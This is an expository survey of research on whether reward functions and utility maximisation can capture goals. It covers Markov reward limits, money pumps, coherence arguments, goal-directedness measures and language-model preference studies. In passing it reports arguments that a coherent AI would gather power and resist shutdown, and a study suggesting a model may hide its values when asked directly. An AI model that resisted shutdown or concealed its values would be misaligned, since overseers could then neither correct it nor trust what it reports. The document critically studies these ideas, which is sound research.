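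Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward function if one exists. They treat the reward for each action in each state as an unknown. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these unknowns, as in the two-room example, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for handling such inequalities, finds the rewards that maximize the gap between good and bad policies. If the largest possible gap is zero, no reward function can express the task.

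When Alice specifies a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because any sequence of one-state improvements from a bad policy to the best one must pass through one of these unacceptable neighbours. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can take any value. If Alice can use only the rewards 0 and 1, finding rewards that match a ranking of policies is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method always works.

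The algorithms can also search for one reward function that works in several environments. Sometimes no single reward works in all of them, even though each has a reward that works. Suppose Bob should press A in state 1 and B in state 2. In one environment, A keeps him in his current state and B moves him to the other, so he ends up staying in state 1. In another, the buttons have the opposite effects, so he ends up staying in state 2. A reward that depends only on the state can favour staying in one state or the other but not both, so Alice has to know which environment Bob is in to choose the reward.

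Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by sampling 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95, and each set usually contained two policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the environment, the size of the set and how much its policies differed. Some tasks were inexpressible in nearly all settings. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other, which fits the two-room proof, since AA and BB differ in every state. The share was also clearly smaller when the acceptable policies had to tie for best than when they only had to beat the unacceptable ones.

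These results show that the failures also occur outside contrived examples. They cannot be used to estimate what share of human goals a reward function cannot express, because people do not choose their goals by drawing policies at random.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from one of the constructed rewards. The environment was a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, where moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Abel and colleagues instead wanted one of two very cautious policies, which move at right angles to the fire whenever they are next to it and rely on slips to make progress. They ran a standard learning algorithm 50 times, for 250 episodes of ten steps each. It quickly learned an acceptable policy with the constructed reward, whereas with the usual reward it ended up slightly short of a perfect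 match. This is fair evidence that the constructed rewards work, but not that they are easier to learn from in general, since the algorithm that built them already had the acceptable policies as input.

### Several objectives at once

Alice can make any one policy optimal, provided it picks a definite action in each state, by giving a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with it and 0 for every other. A defender of reward might argue that she rarely needs a whole set of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept that any such policy can be made optimal, but they define a task as a ranking of all policies because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best one. Under Alice's scheme, a robot that follows the ideal policy on 99 steps out of 100 and drives into a wall on the remaining step would score higher than one that is harmlessly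 slow on five steps.

Skalse and Abate first consider tasks with several rewards and a rule that combines them to rank policies. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so, which excludes many natural rules.

Suppose a biology student can choose among three courses of study. One would bring her to a level of 10 in genetics and 0 in ecology, another to 0 and 10, and the third to 4 in both. If she cares about her weaker subject, the third is best. With a weight of $w$ on genetics and $1-w$ on ecology, the specialised courses score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. At least one of these scores is always 5 or more, while the balanced course always scores 4, so no weights rank it first. One reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as Silver and colleagues had written, but Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point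 out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that such combinations miss some of the best compromises.

However, a single number is enough here, because a utility function can give each outcome the lower of its two levels, which makes the balanced course worth 4 and the others 0. The difficulty arises when the rule applies to averages. Skalse and Abate discuss a rule that ranks policies by the lowest of their expected totals. Under this rule, each specialised course scores 0, but a coin toss between them scores 5 because it averages 5 in both subjects. No utility function can produce this ranking, because a coin toss between two options of equal utility has that same utility. The rule therefore violates independence. It also oddly favours the coin toss over the balanced course, although the toss is certain to leave the student ignorant of one subject.

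Limits on averages cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to trade off safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose it maximises profit as long as its average energy balance is not negative. A slow route earns 1 with a balance of 0. A fast route earns 3, but its balance of −1 breaks the limit, so the taxi prefers the slow one. Now replace each route with a coin flip between that route and staying parked at a charger, which earns nothing and has a balance of +1. The slow mixture earns 0.5 on average. The fast one earns 1.5 with an average balance of 0, so it is allowed and the taxi prefers it. Mixing both routes with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

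A lexicographic goal puts its objectives in strict order and uses each one only to break ties on those before it. If safety comes first and speed second, a slow safe trip is better than a fast trip with any chance of a crash. No gamble between a fast safe trip and a crash is therefore exactly as good as the slow safe trip, so the goal violates continuity. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward is equivalent to a lexicographic goal if two of the goal's objectives each distinguish between policies and rank them in orders that are neither identical nor exactly reversed. Few people put safety strictly first when they cross a street, but an engineer might want a machine to do so.

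Vamplew and colleagues recommend giving an agent a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. They argue that, in practice, an agent that tracks the objectives separately can learn about all of them and adapt quickly when their importance changes. An agent that has received only the sum has no record of the separate rewards. This seems a good reason for designers to use vectors, whether or not the ranking at any one moment has a scalar form.

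Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have no single primary objective. Salt alone produces several signals, from taste receptors, digestion and detectors of salt concentration in the blood. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that one reward signal could not combine such signals. This is good evidence that animals do not work by adding up one signal. A utility function could still describe their choices, though, since a function over whole histories can make the value of food depend on how long ago the animal ate.

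### Risk and possibility

People often want a machine to avoid risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would apply a function that flattens out as the total reward grows, such as the square root, which makes the certain option worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

Changing a Markov reward cannot, in general, make an agent more cautious about risk without also changing how it ranks sequences of states and actions. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence in the same order, with a discount of at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. The two rewards therefore produce the same attitude to risk. Intuitively, a cautious agent values the next unit of reward according to how much it has already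 collected, and a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is either 1 or 2 and averages 1.5. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. With a penalty of more than 2 for each unit of variance in the total, the agent should choose the opposite, which requires remembering the first reward.

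One exception is an environment shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way and so reveals what came before. A designer could then attach any reward to the final states, but would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not carry over to another environment. Silver and colleagues claimed that one reward can represent risk-averse utilities. This is true if the reward or the state can include the running total, but false for Markov rewards without it.

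Skalse and Abate call a further class of tasks modal, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back, but not to use it. A student who chooses courses that keep several careers open has a similar goal. In any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward for such a task by listing the states from which return is possible. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in every environment. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation because people use reinforcement learning when they do not know the environment in advance. They add that specialised algorithms already exist for some tasks in all three of their classes, so a machine may still be able to learn a goal that has no Markov reward.

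### Conflicting values and incomparable goods

Even a utility function over whole histories may not be able to express some goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) recounts an argument by Peter Eckersley, who applied impossibility theorems from ethics to AI. The theorems start from principles that most people accept and show that together they imply a cycle in which each state of the world must be better than the next. If X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X, a utility function would need $u(X)>u(Y)>u(Z)>u(X)$, which no numbers can satisfy.

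The oldest of these results about populations is the mere addition paradox. It starts with 100 people whose lives have a value of 10 each. Adding 100 people with lives worth 2 seems no worse, since the newcomers' lives are worth living and nobody loses. Raising the newcomers to 7 and lowering the others to 7 then seems better, since the total rises from 1,200 to 1,400 and everyone is equal. Yet many people think that 200 lives at 7 are worse than the original 100 at 10.

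One can reply that these judgements are inconsistent and that anyone who holds them should give one up. A designer who has to write an objective function must do so, but ethicists disagree about which one should go. Eckersley suggested making the objective uncertain instead, by leaving some options unranked or by spreading probability over several complete rankings. The designer then doesn't have to choose a principle arbitrarily, but the machine still needs a way to act when the rankings disagree.

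Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, objects to using only real numbers as rewards. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, so enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. But John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are so superior that people would not give them up for any quantity of a lesser one. Similarly, the designer of a reward function for cancer treatment may want the patient's death to count as worse than any amount of other harm. An infinite penalty breaks standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one.

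Alexander makes the point precisely with an agent that composes songs. Suppose there is an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. He calls a measure accurate if a significant improvement always adds at least some fixed amount to the score. If that amount is 1, the first song scores 0 and the most beautiful song scores 1,000, then the song 1,001 places after the first scores at least 1,001, higher than the most beautiful song. The same thing eventually happens whatever the two starting scores and the fixed amount are.

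The scores could instead rise by shrinking amounts, such as 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and never reach 1. This preserves the order, but later improvements add almost nothing to the score, so it is not accurate in Alexander's sense. Whether it misrepresents a composer depends on which gambles she would accept. If, for each song in the series, she is indifferent between that song and some gamble between the supreme song and the first song, the shrinking scores may describe her correctly. If she would take any chance of the supreme song, however small, over every song in the series, she violates continuity.

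Replacing an infinite reward with a very large number can lead an agent to choose the wrong action. Alexander gives an example with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on the others. Suppose the designer replaces infinity with 1,000,000. After press 1,048,576, the agent needs another 1,048,576 presses of the blue button to get the next million. The same number of presses on the red button would give 1,048,576, so the agent wrongly chooses red. The designer could make the blue button's reward grow along with the waits, but Alexander thinks this amounts to writing the correct behaviour into the reward, which is possible only because the example is so simple.

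He suggests that designers could either tell an agent which of two options is better without giving it numbers, or use number systems that contain infinite quantities. One such system adds levels of importance and compares two numbers at the highest level where they differ. He shows that this system still has too few levels for some mathematical tasks. He considers the surreal numbers, a much larger system, more promising but hardly practical.

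Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a general agent should at least be able to attempt tasks of this kind. The mathematics shows only that real-valued rewards cannot accurately score every such task. A system could learn from ordinary rewards on many other tasks and then understand and attempt one of these, much as a music student who has only received marks out of 100 can still try to write the most beautiful song possible.

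### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The strongest reply to most of these examples is that only the Markov restriction causes the problem. Any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms has a utility for every history, so a designer can use the conversion described earlier and reward the agent at each step with the change in utility, $r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that nothing more is necessary and describe the result as trivial.

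In the two rooms, suppose a history has utility 1 if the agent's first two presses match and 0 otherwise. The agent gets no reward for the first press and a reward of 1 for the second if it matches. A cautious agent's reward can depend on its running total, and the biology student's on the weaker of her two subjects. Because the reward is the change in utility, the agent also loses reward when it makes things worse. Abel and Ho show why this matters with a runner who rewards herself for each improvement on the previous day's time but doesn't penalize herself for slower days. Her best plan is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. Penalizing slower days removes this incentive.

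This reply does not help with cycles, lexicographic goals or rules about averages, since those violate the four axioms. It works for all other goals, but it requires extra memory. The two-room task needs only one extra bit, which records the button the agent pressed first. Adding that bit to the state makes the reward Markov again. Other goals need far more memory, in the worst case enough for the entire history, and an agent with just two actions can produce over a million different action sequences in 20 steps. For a novel, the reward for the next page would depend on all the pages before it.

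The larger drawback of rewards based on histories may be that they make learning harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the agent returning to the same state many times and finding out which actions lead to reward there. A complete history never recurs, because it grows with every step. The agent therefore has to generalise from similar histories, and someone has to work out which similarities matter. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

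The reply also assumes that every history already has a utility. That assumption is fine if the question is whether some reward function exists. But a designer who wants a machine to write a good novel still has to say how good each possible draft is, and the formula only splits that value into rewards over time.

### Comparing goal languages

Abel and Ho treat reward as one of many languages for stating goals. They compare which preferences each language can express and what it makes easy to compute. Part of their comparison is below, where "more" means that a language can express more than Markov reward.

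| Goal language | What the agent aims for | What it can express | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | the largest discounted total | the baseline | dynamic programming |
| Average reward | the highest reward per step in the long run | more | dynamic programming |
| Lexicographic | objectives in strict order | more | no dynamic programming |
| Satisficing | a result that is good enough | more | unknown |
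| Temporal logic | conditions on the order of events | more, including timing | dynamic programming and logical combination |
| Reward programs | whatever score a program computes | more, including timing | varies |

Temporal logic can express goals such as "visit the library, then go home, and never enter the road". Dynamic programming still works for these goals because a small state machine can track which parts of the instruction the agent has already carried out, much like the extra bit in the two-room task. This makes temporal logic a good compromise when a goal depends on the past in a few specific ways, though someone still has to supply the conditions.

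Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 impossibility result by saying it holds in every finite environment. The original theorem is only that some environments have tasks that no reward function can express. In an environment with a single state, a reward function can express any task defined as a set of acceptable policies, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

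They also speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can ultimately be expressed as some kind of preference relation. This claim is much weaker than the reward hypothesis, since a preference relation may be incomplete or lexicographic. But it still requires the agent to have preferences among the options, and a beginner who sets out to learn biology may not yet have a preference between two theories she has never heard of.

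## Whether capable agents must act like utility maximisers

Cyclic rankings, strict priorities and incomparable goods all violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so no utility function represents an agent with such preferences. This would matter little if capable agents never had them. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

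*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs the argument as follows. If an agent violates any of the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept even though they guarantee it a loss. Developers will put enormous effort into making advanced AI competent, and competent agents do not accept such losses. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if it maximised expected utility, whatever it computes internally. People who use this argument often go on to predict that such an AI would gather power and resources and resist being shut down.

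### Paying to go in circles

Omohundro's example, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, concerns someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. She will pay $1 for a taxi to any city she prefers to the one she is in. Starting in San Jose, she pays $1 to go to San Francisco, $1 to go on to Oakland and $1 to return to San Jose. She now has $3 less and the same preferences, so she sets off again. If she started with $30, she has nothing left after ten rounds.

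This is a money pump. She wanted to take every ride, but if she would rather have more money than less, the whole trip is worse by her own standards than staying at home. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated, because another strategy is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

A reader who replied to a critique of these arguments turned the example into a small theorem. Let $A(x,y)$ be the most an agent would pay to move from $x$ to $y$, counted as negative if it would demand payment instead. Suppose no round trip has a positive total. Then if $A(x,y)$ and $A(y,z)$ are both positive, $A(z,x)$ must be negative, since otherwise the trip from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$ would have a positive total. The taxi passenger violates the assumption, because each of the three numbers is 1 and the total is 3.

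The theorem rules out cycles, but it assumes that the agent has a price for moving between any two situations, and so can already compare them.

### The gap at completeness

*There Are No Coherence Theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that writers on AI risk had cited and finds that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and its relatives connect axioms about preferences to a utility function, but do not concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, which can be coherent even if its preferences are not. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

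Completeness is easy to overlook because an agent facing two options always ends up doing something. If it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Thornley tells these apart by improving one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar.

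The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such people. Suppose one of them owns the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she may accept, since she does not prefer what she has. The trader then offers to swap the egg back for the album but keeps the dollar. She may accept again, which would leave her a dollar poorer.

Unlike the taxi passenger, she doesn't prefer what she is offered to what she has, so she could refuse either trade without going against her preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, she can't trade the album for the egg alone.

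Thornley proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z, and that Y is worse than X. If it goes on, the rule requires it to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then Y and Z would both be worse than X, so the agent would have taken X at the start.

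If the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, it may still lose out, but Thornley blames this on its ignorance rather than its preferences. He treats the money pumps for the other three axioms in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) as the most careful versions, and notes that they assume completeness, so they are in doubt if completeness is.

The reader who supplied the small theorem accepted the mathematics but disputed the charge of error, because plain-English summaries of theorems rarely list every assumption. Other critics had already objected, in different words, that nothing forces an agent to have preferences. The reader also thought that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI will have goals. In another reply to *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, a commenter argued that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and had to consider other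 ways of exploiting agents with incomplete preferences.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does succeed if the aim is only to model what an AI does, not how it decides. He does not develop the point, but an example suggests why he may be right. Suppose a charity can use its first grant either to teach two people to read or to help two people live to sixty. It cannot rank these options, and it teaches two. With its second grant it could teach three people or help two live to sixty, and it helps two. It has now taught two people and helped two, but it could have taught three and helped two by choosing the other option each time.

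If the charity knows about both grants and applies Thornley's rule to the combined results, it must spend the second grant on teaching as well. A charity that simply valued teaching more would have done the same. In general, if an agent considers a series of choices at once and avoids every dominated result, some complete ranking would have led to the same result. But nobody could have used that ranking to predict the charity's choices, because the charity could just as well have begun by helping people live longer. The rule also requires the charity to remember what it has turned down, which a fixed ranking of outcomes does not.

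### What immunity is worth

Even an agent with complete preferences can violate continuity without a guaranteed loss. Consider an AI that treats an infinite amount of suffering as worse than any finite harm. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of such suffering, a 1% risk or even a 0.0001% risk. Bales points out that this looks strange but is not a money pump, because the penny buys something the AI wants, a lower risk of suffering. An engineer who designs an AI to put safety strictly before speed creates an agent of this kind.

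Bales also questions whether competent agents would bother to make themselves immune. Company boards face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote. On a board of three, two members may prefer plan X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X. The board then has cyclic preferences like the taxi passenger's, even though each member's ranking is consistent. Companies still keep voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

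A money pump can exploit an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. An agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose out to fraud, threats and people who know more about the stock market. Bales thinks developers may do better to work on these dangers than on making agents satisfy the axioms, especially since choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would is computationally intractable when the agent represents the world in fine detail.

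An AI with cyclic preferences might not want to correct them in its successors. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it preferred A to C, it would pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

The comparison with boards is limited, because a board meets every few weeks and can change its agenda when someone tries to manipulate it, whereas an AI system that deals with millions of strangers gives them many chances to discover a cycle in its preferences. Bales accepts that pressure for competence would push AI towards behaving like a maximiser, particularly in situations it meets often or where others try to exploit it. This weaker conclusion seems right, and it allows an AI to have incomplete or inconsistent preferences about matters that seldom come up.

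### Any behaviour maximises something

Even the weaker conclusion may not predict anything. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences seem cyclic, but it may want a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted for 3 pence. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with air travel. People often pay an airline to fly them somewhere and back, and they don't feel cheated when they end up where they started.

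The triviality objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, but nobody would expect it to seize power. An agent can therefore act as if it maximises a utility function without having anything people would ordinarily call a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the objection to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who set it out in 2018. Richard Ngo was among those who continued the discussion in 2019.

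The objection also weakens the money pump. If an outcome can be a whole history, the taxi passenger may enjoy the tour, and no series of trades could prove that she has lost anything. She is losing if outcomes consist only of a city and a sum of money, but then the argument depends on already knowing that she cares about nothing else. Defenders of coherence arguments can accept this, since their examples usually specify what the agent wants, but then they cannot claim to derive an AI's behaviour from competence alone.

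Bales concludes that the model is informative only when something limits which utility functions an agent could have. The agent's possible beliefs must be limited too, because a man who walks into a wall may be maximising his chance of reaching the shop if he thinks the wall is a door. Researchers might find these limits by studying how developers train current systems, or they might argue that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. As Bales recognises, the argument then loses much of its appeal, because it had seemed to work without such knowledge. Once researchers know roughly what an AI wants, they may not learn much more from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

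### Testing whether a goal predicts behaviour

A utility function inferred from an agent's behaviour after the fact fits that behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. One remedy is to prefer simple functions. Laurent Orseau and colleagues did this in 2018 by giving utility functions with shorter programs a higher prior probability, much as the Legg-Hutter measure gives more weight to simple environments. Suppose a mouse makes 1,000 choices between left and right and always moves towards some cheese. A utility function that lists every choice takes about 1,000 bits, as many as the record of the choices itself. If "get the cheese" takes 50 bits and predicts every choice, it is about 950 bits shorter than the list.

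*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a different remedy. It restricts the utility function to chosen features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and excludes the agent's own actions. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour. MEG is how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function $U$ than by assuming that it acts at random.

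To calculate it, they first need to know how an agent that pursues $U$ would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour would exclude clumsy agents, so they consider every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random policy that achieves the corresponding expected utility. In an environment where the agent can see the current state, these policies have the Boltzmann form, with $\beta$ again setting how reliably the agent picks better actions. The measure is

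$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted one, $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the action and state at step $t$, and $n$ is the number of available actions.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, which corresponds to $\beta=\log 2$. This prediction gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx-0.50$. A random guess gives $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

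Changing the scale or zero point of the utilities does not change the score, as one would want. A random agent and an agent that cannot influence the outcome it supposedly wants both score 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. By the same reasoning, a version of AIXI that minimises reward would count as highly goal-directed.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where the agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1, and the wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square towards the cliff. One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of the best policy for each size. The other made a good policy act at random some of the time. They measured MEG first for the environment's actual reward and then for the best-fitting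 utility function that a small neural network could find.

| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
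| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, because more policies do well at an easier task and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its behaviour better than the one it was trained on. In the first row, the best-fitting function scored lower than the actual reward, although it should have scored at least as high if the network could represent that reward. The search probably missed the best function, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that this method gives only a lower bound.

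The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 when one move in ten is random seems too steep, since the agent still takes the best action more than 90% of the time. The score probably falls this far because serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones under the Boltzmann model, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to be towards the cliff as in any other direction. An agent can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit the model, even if it pursues the goal quite reliably.

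Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are not very damaging. For instance, a mouse looking for cheese in a maze without any behaves just like one wandering at random. MEG gives both a score of 0, which seems right because the behaviour contains no evidence of a goal. A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can fit both broad and narrow descriptions of a goal. A mouse's behaviour in one maze can fit wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese or just wanting to stop being hungry. In CliffWorld, "reach the goal region" and "reach its nearest squares" both describe the agent.

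Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is mostly correct, but we can still learn something by comparing two systems using the same model. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the result depends on which features one measures, and that a low score may mean one has missed the relevant feature. They also concede that a goal that fits a system's behaviour in familiar conditions may not fit it in new ones. If the cheese is always on the left, "go left" and "get the cheese" predict behaviour equally well. Experimenters can tell these goals apart by moving the cheese, but they can't test every change to the environment.

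The calculation may also be intractable for large environments, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on small grids. Rajcic and Søgaard add that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed to work this out grows exponentially. MacDermott and colleagues also say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little, because its text is its action and the triviality objection applies again.

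### Language models that answer consistently

Researchers can ask a language model about its preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked which outcome each model preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each option.

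They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next around a mean. The probability of choosing outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $d$ is the mean for $x$ minus the mean for $y$, $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. Good predictions across many pairs indicate that one set of utilities summarises the answers.

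The fit improved as models grew larger. Larger models also chose more decisively, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. When the options included gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, larger models gave them utilities closer to the average utility of their possible results. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict an outcome's utility from the activity inside the network, and did so more accurately in larger models.

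Their best evidence about choices outside the two-letter format came from open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but in a considerable share of answers the model picked something it had ranked lower.

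Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems, some of them alarming. They compared the utilities of different numbers of lives and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. The denial could be evidence that the model hides its values, or that it has no settled view and responds to the form of the question.

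The design cannot show that the preferences are complete in the sense that matters to Thornley, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that splits its answers evenly could be indifferent or have a gap. It could also be choosing "A" every time, which produces an even split when answers from both orders of the options are combined. In Thornley's test, an experimenter would add a dollar to one option. If the model still split its answers, indifference would be an unlikely explanation.

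Other studies that used different questioning methods found less consistency. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which the apparent coherence of a model's values depended strongly on how it was questioned, and other work in which models' stated preferences differed from the preferences revealed by their choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for amounts instead of rankings. If a model judges that a person would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also judge that the person would pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements.

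These judgements concerned a person's preferences rather than the model's own, so they do not contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But they are a reason to be cautious about the exchange rates between lives. A model could rank outcomes consistently even if the differences in utility between them were unreliable, and the ten-to-one figure depends on those differences.

### From answers to actions

A spreadsheet could store a number for each of the 500 outcomes and, given any two, return the one with the larger number. Its ranking would contain no cycles, but it would do nothing to bring any outcome about. A system that pursues a goal also has to act on its ranking when it is doing something other than comparing outcomes.

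In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for this: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the forced choices, using policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

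The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese to English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each pair of entries had one written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and one written for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged 8,400 pairs without being told which entry was which.

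Entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models had room to write better, since urging them to try harder produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time.

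A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that saving lives is good even at the bottom of the ranking, so the models had a reason to do well in both cases. But Zhou and Ackerman also found that offering a preferred outcome worked no better than offering none, which weakens this reply. The models did take some account of consequences, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may reflect a trained reluctance to help with harmful projects more than a general effort to improve the world.

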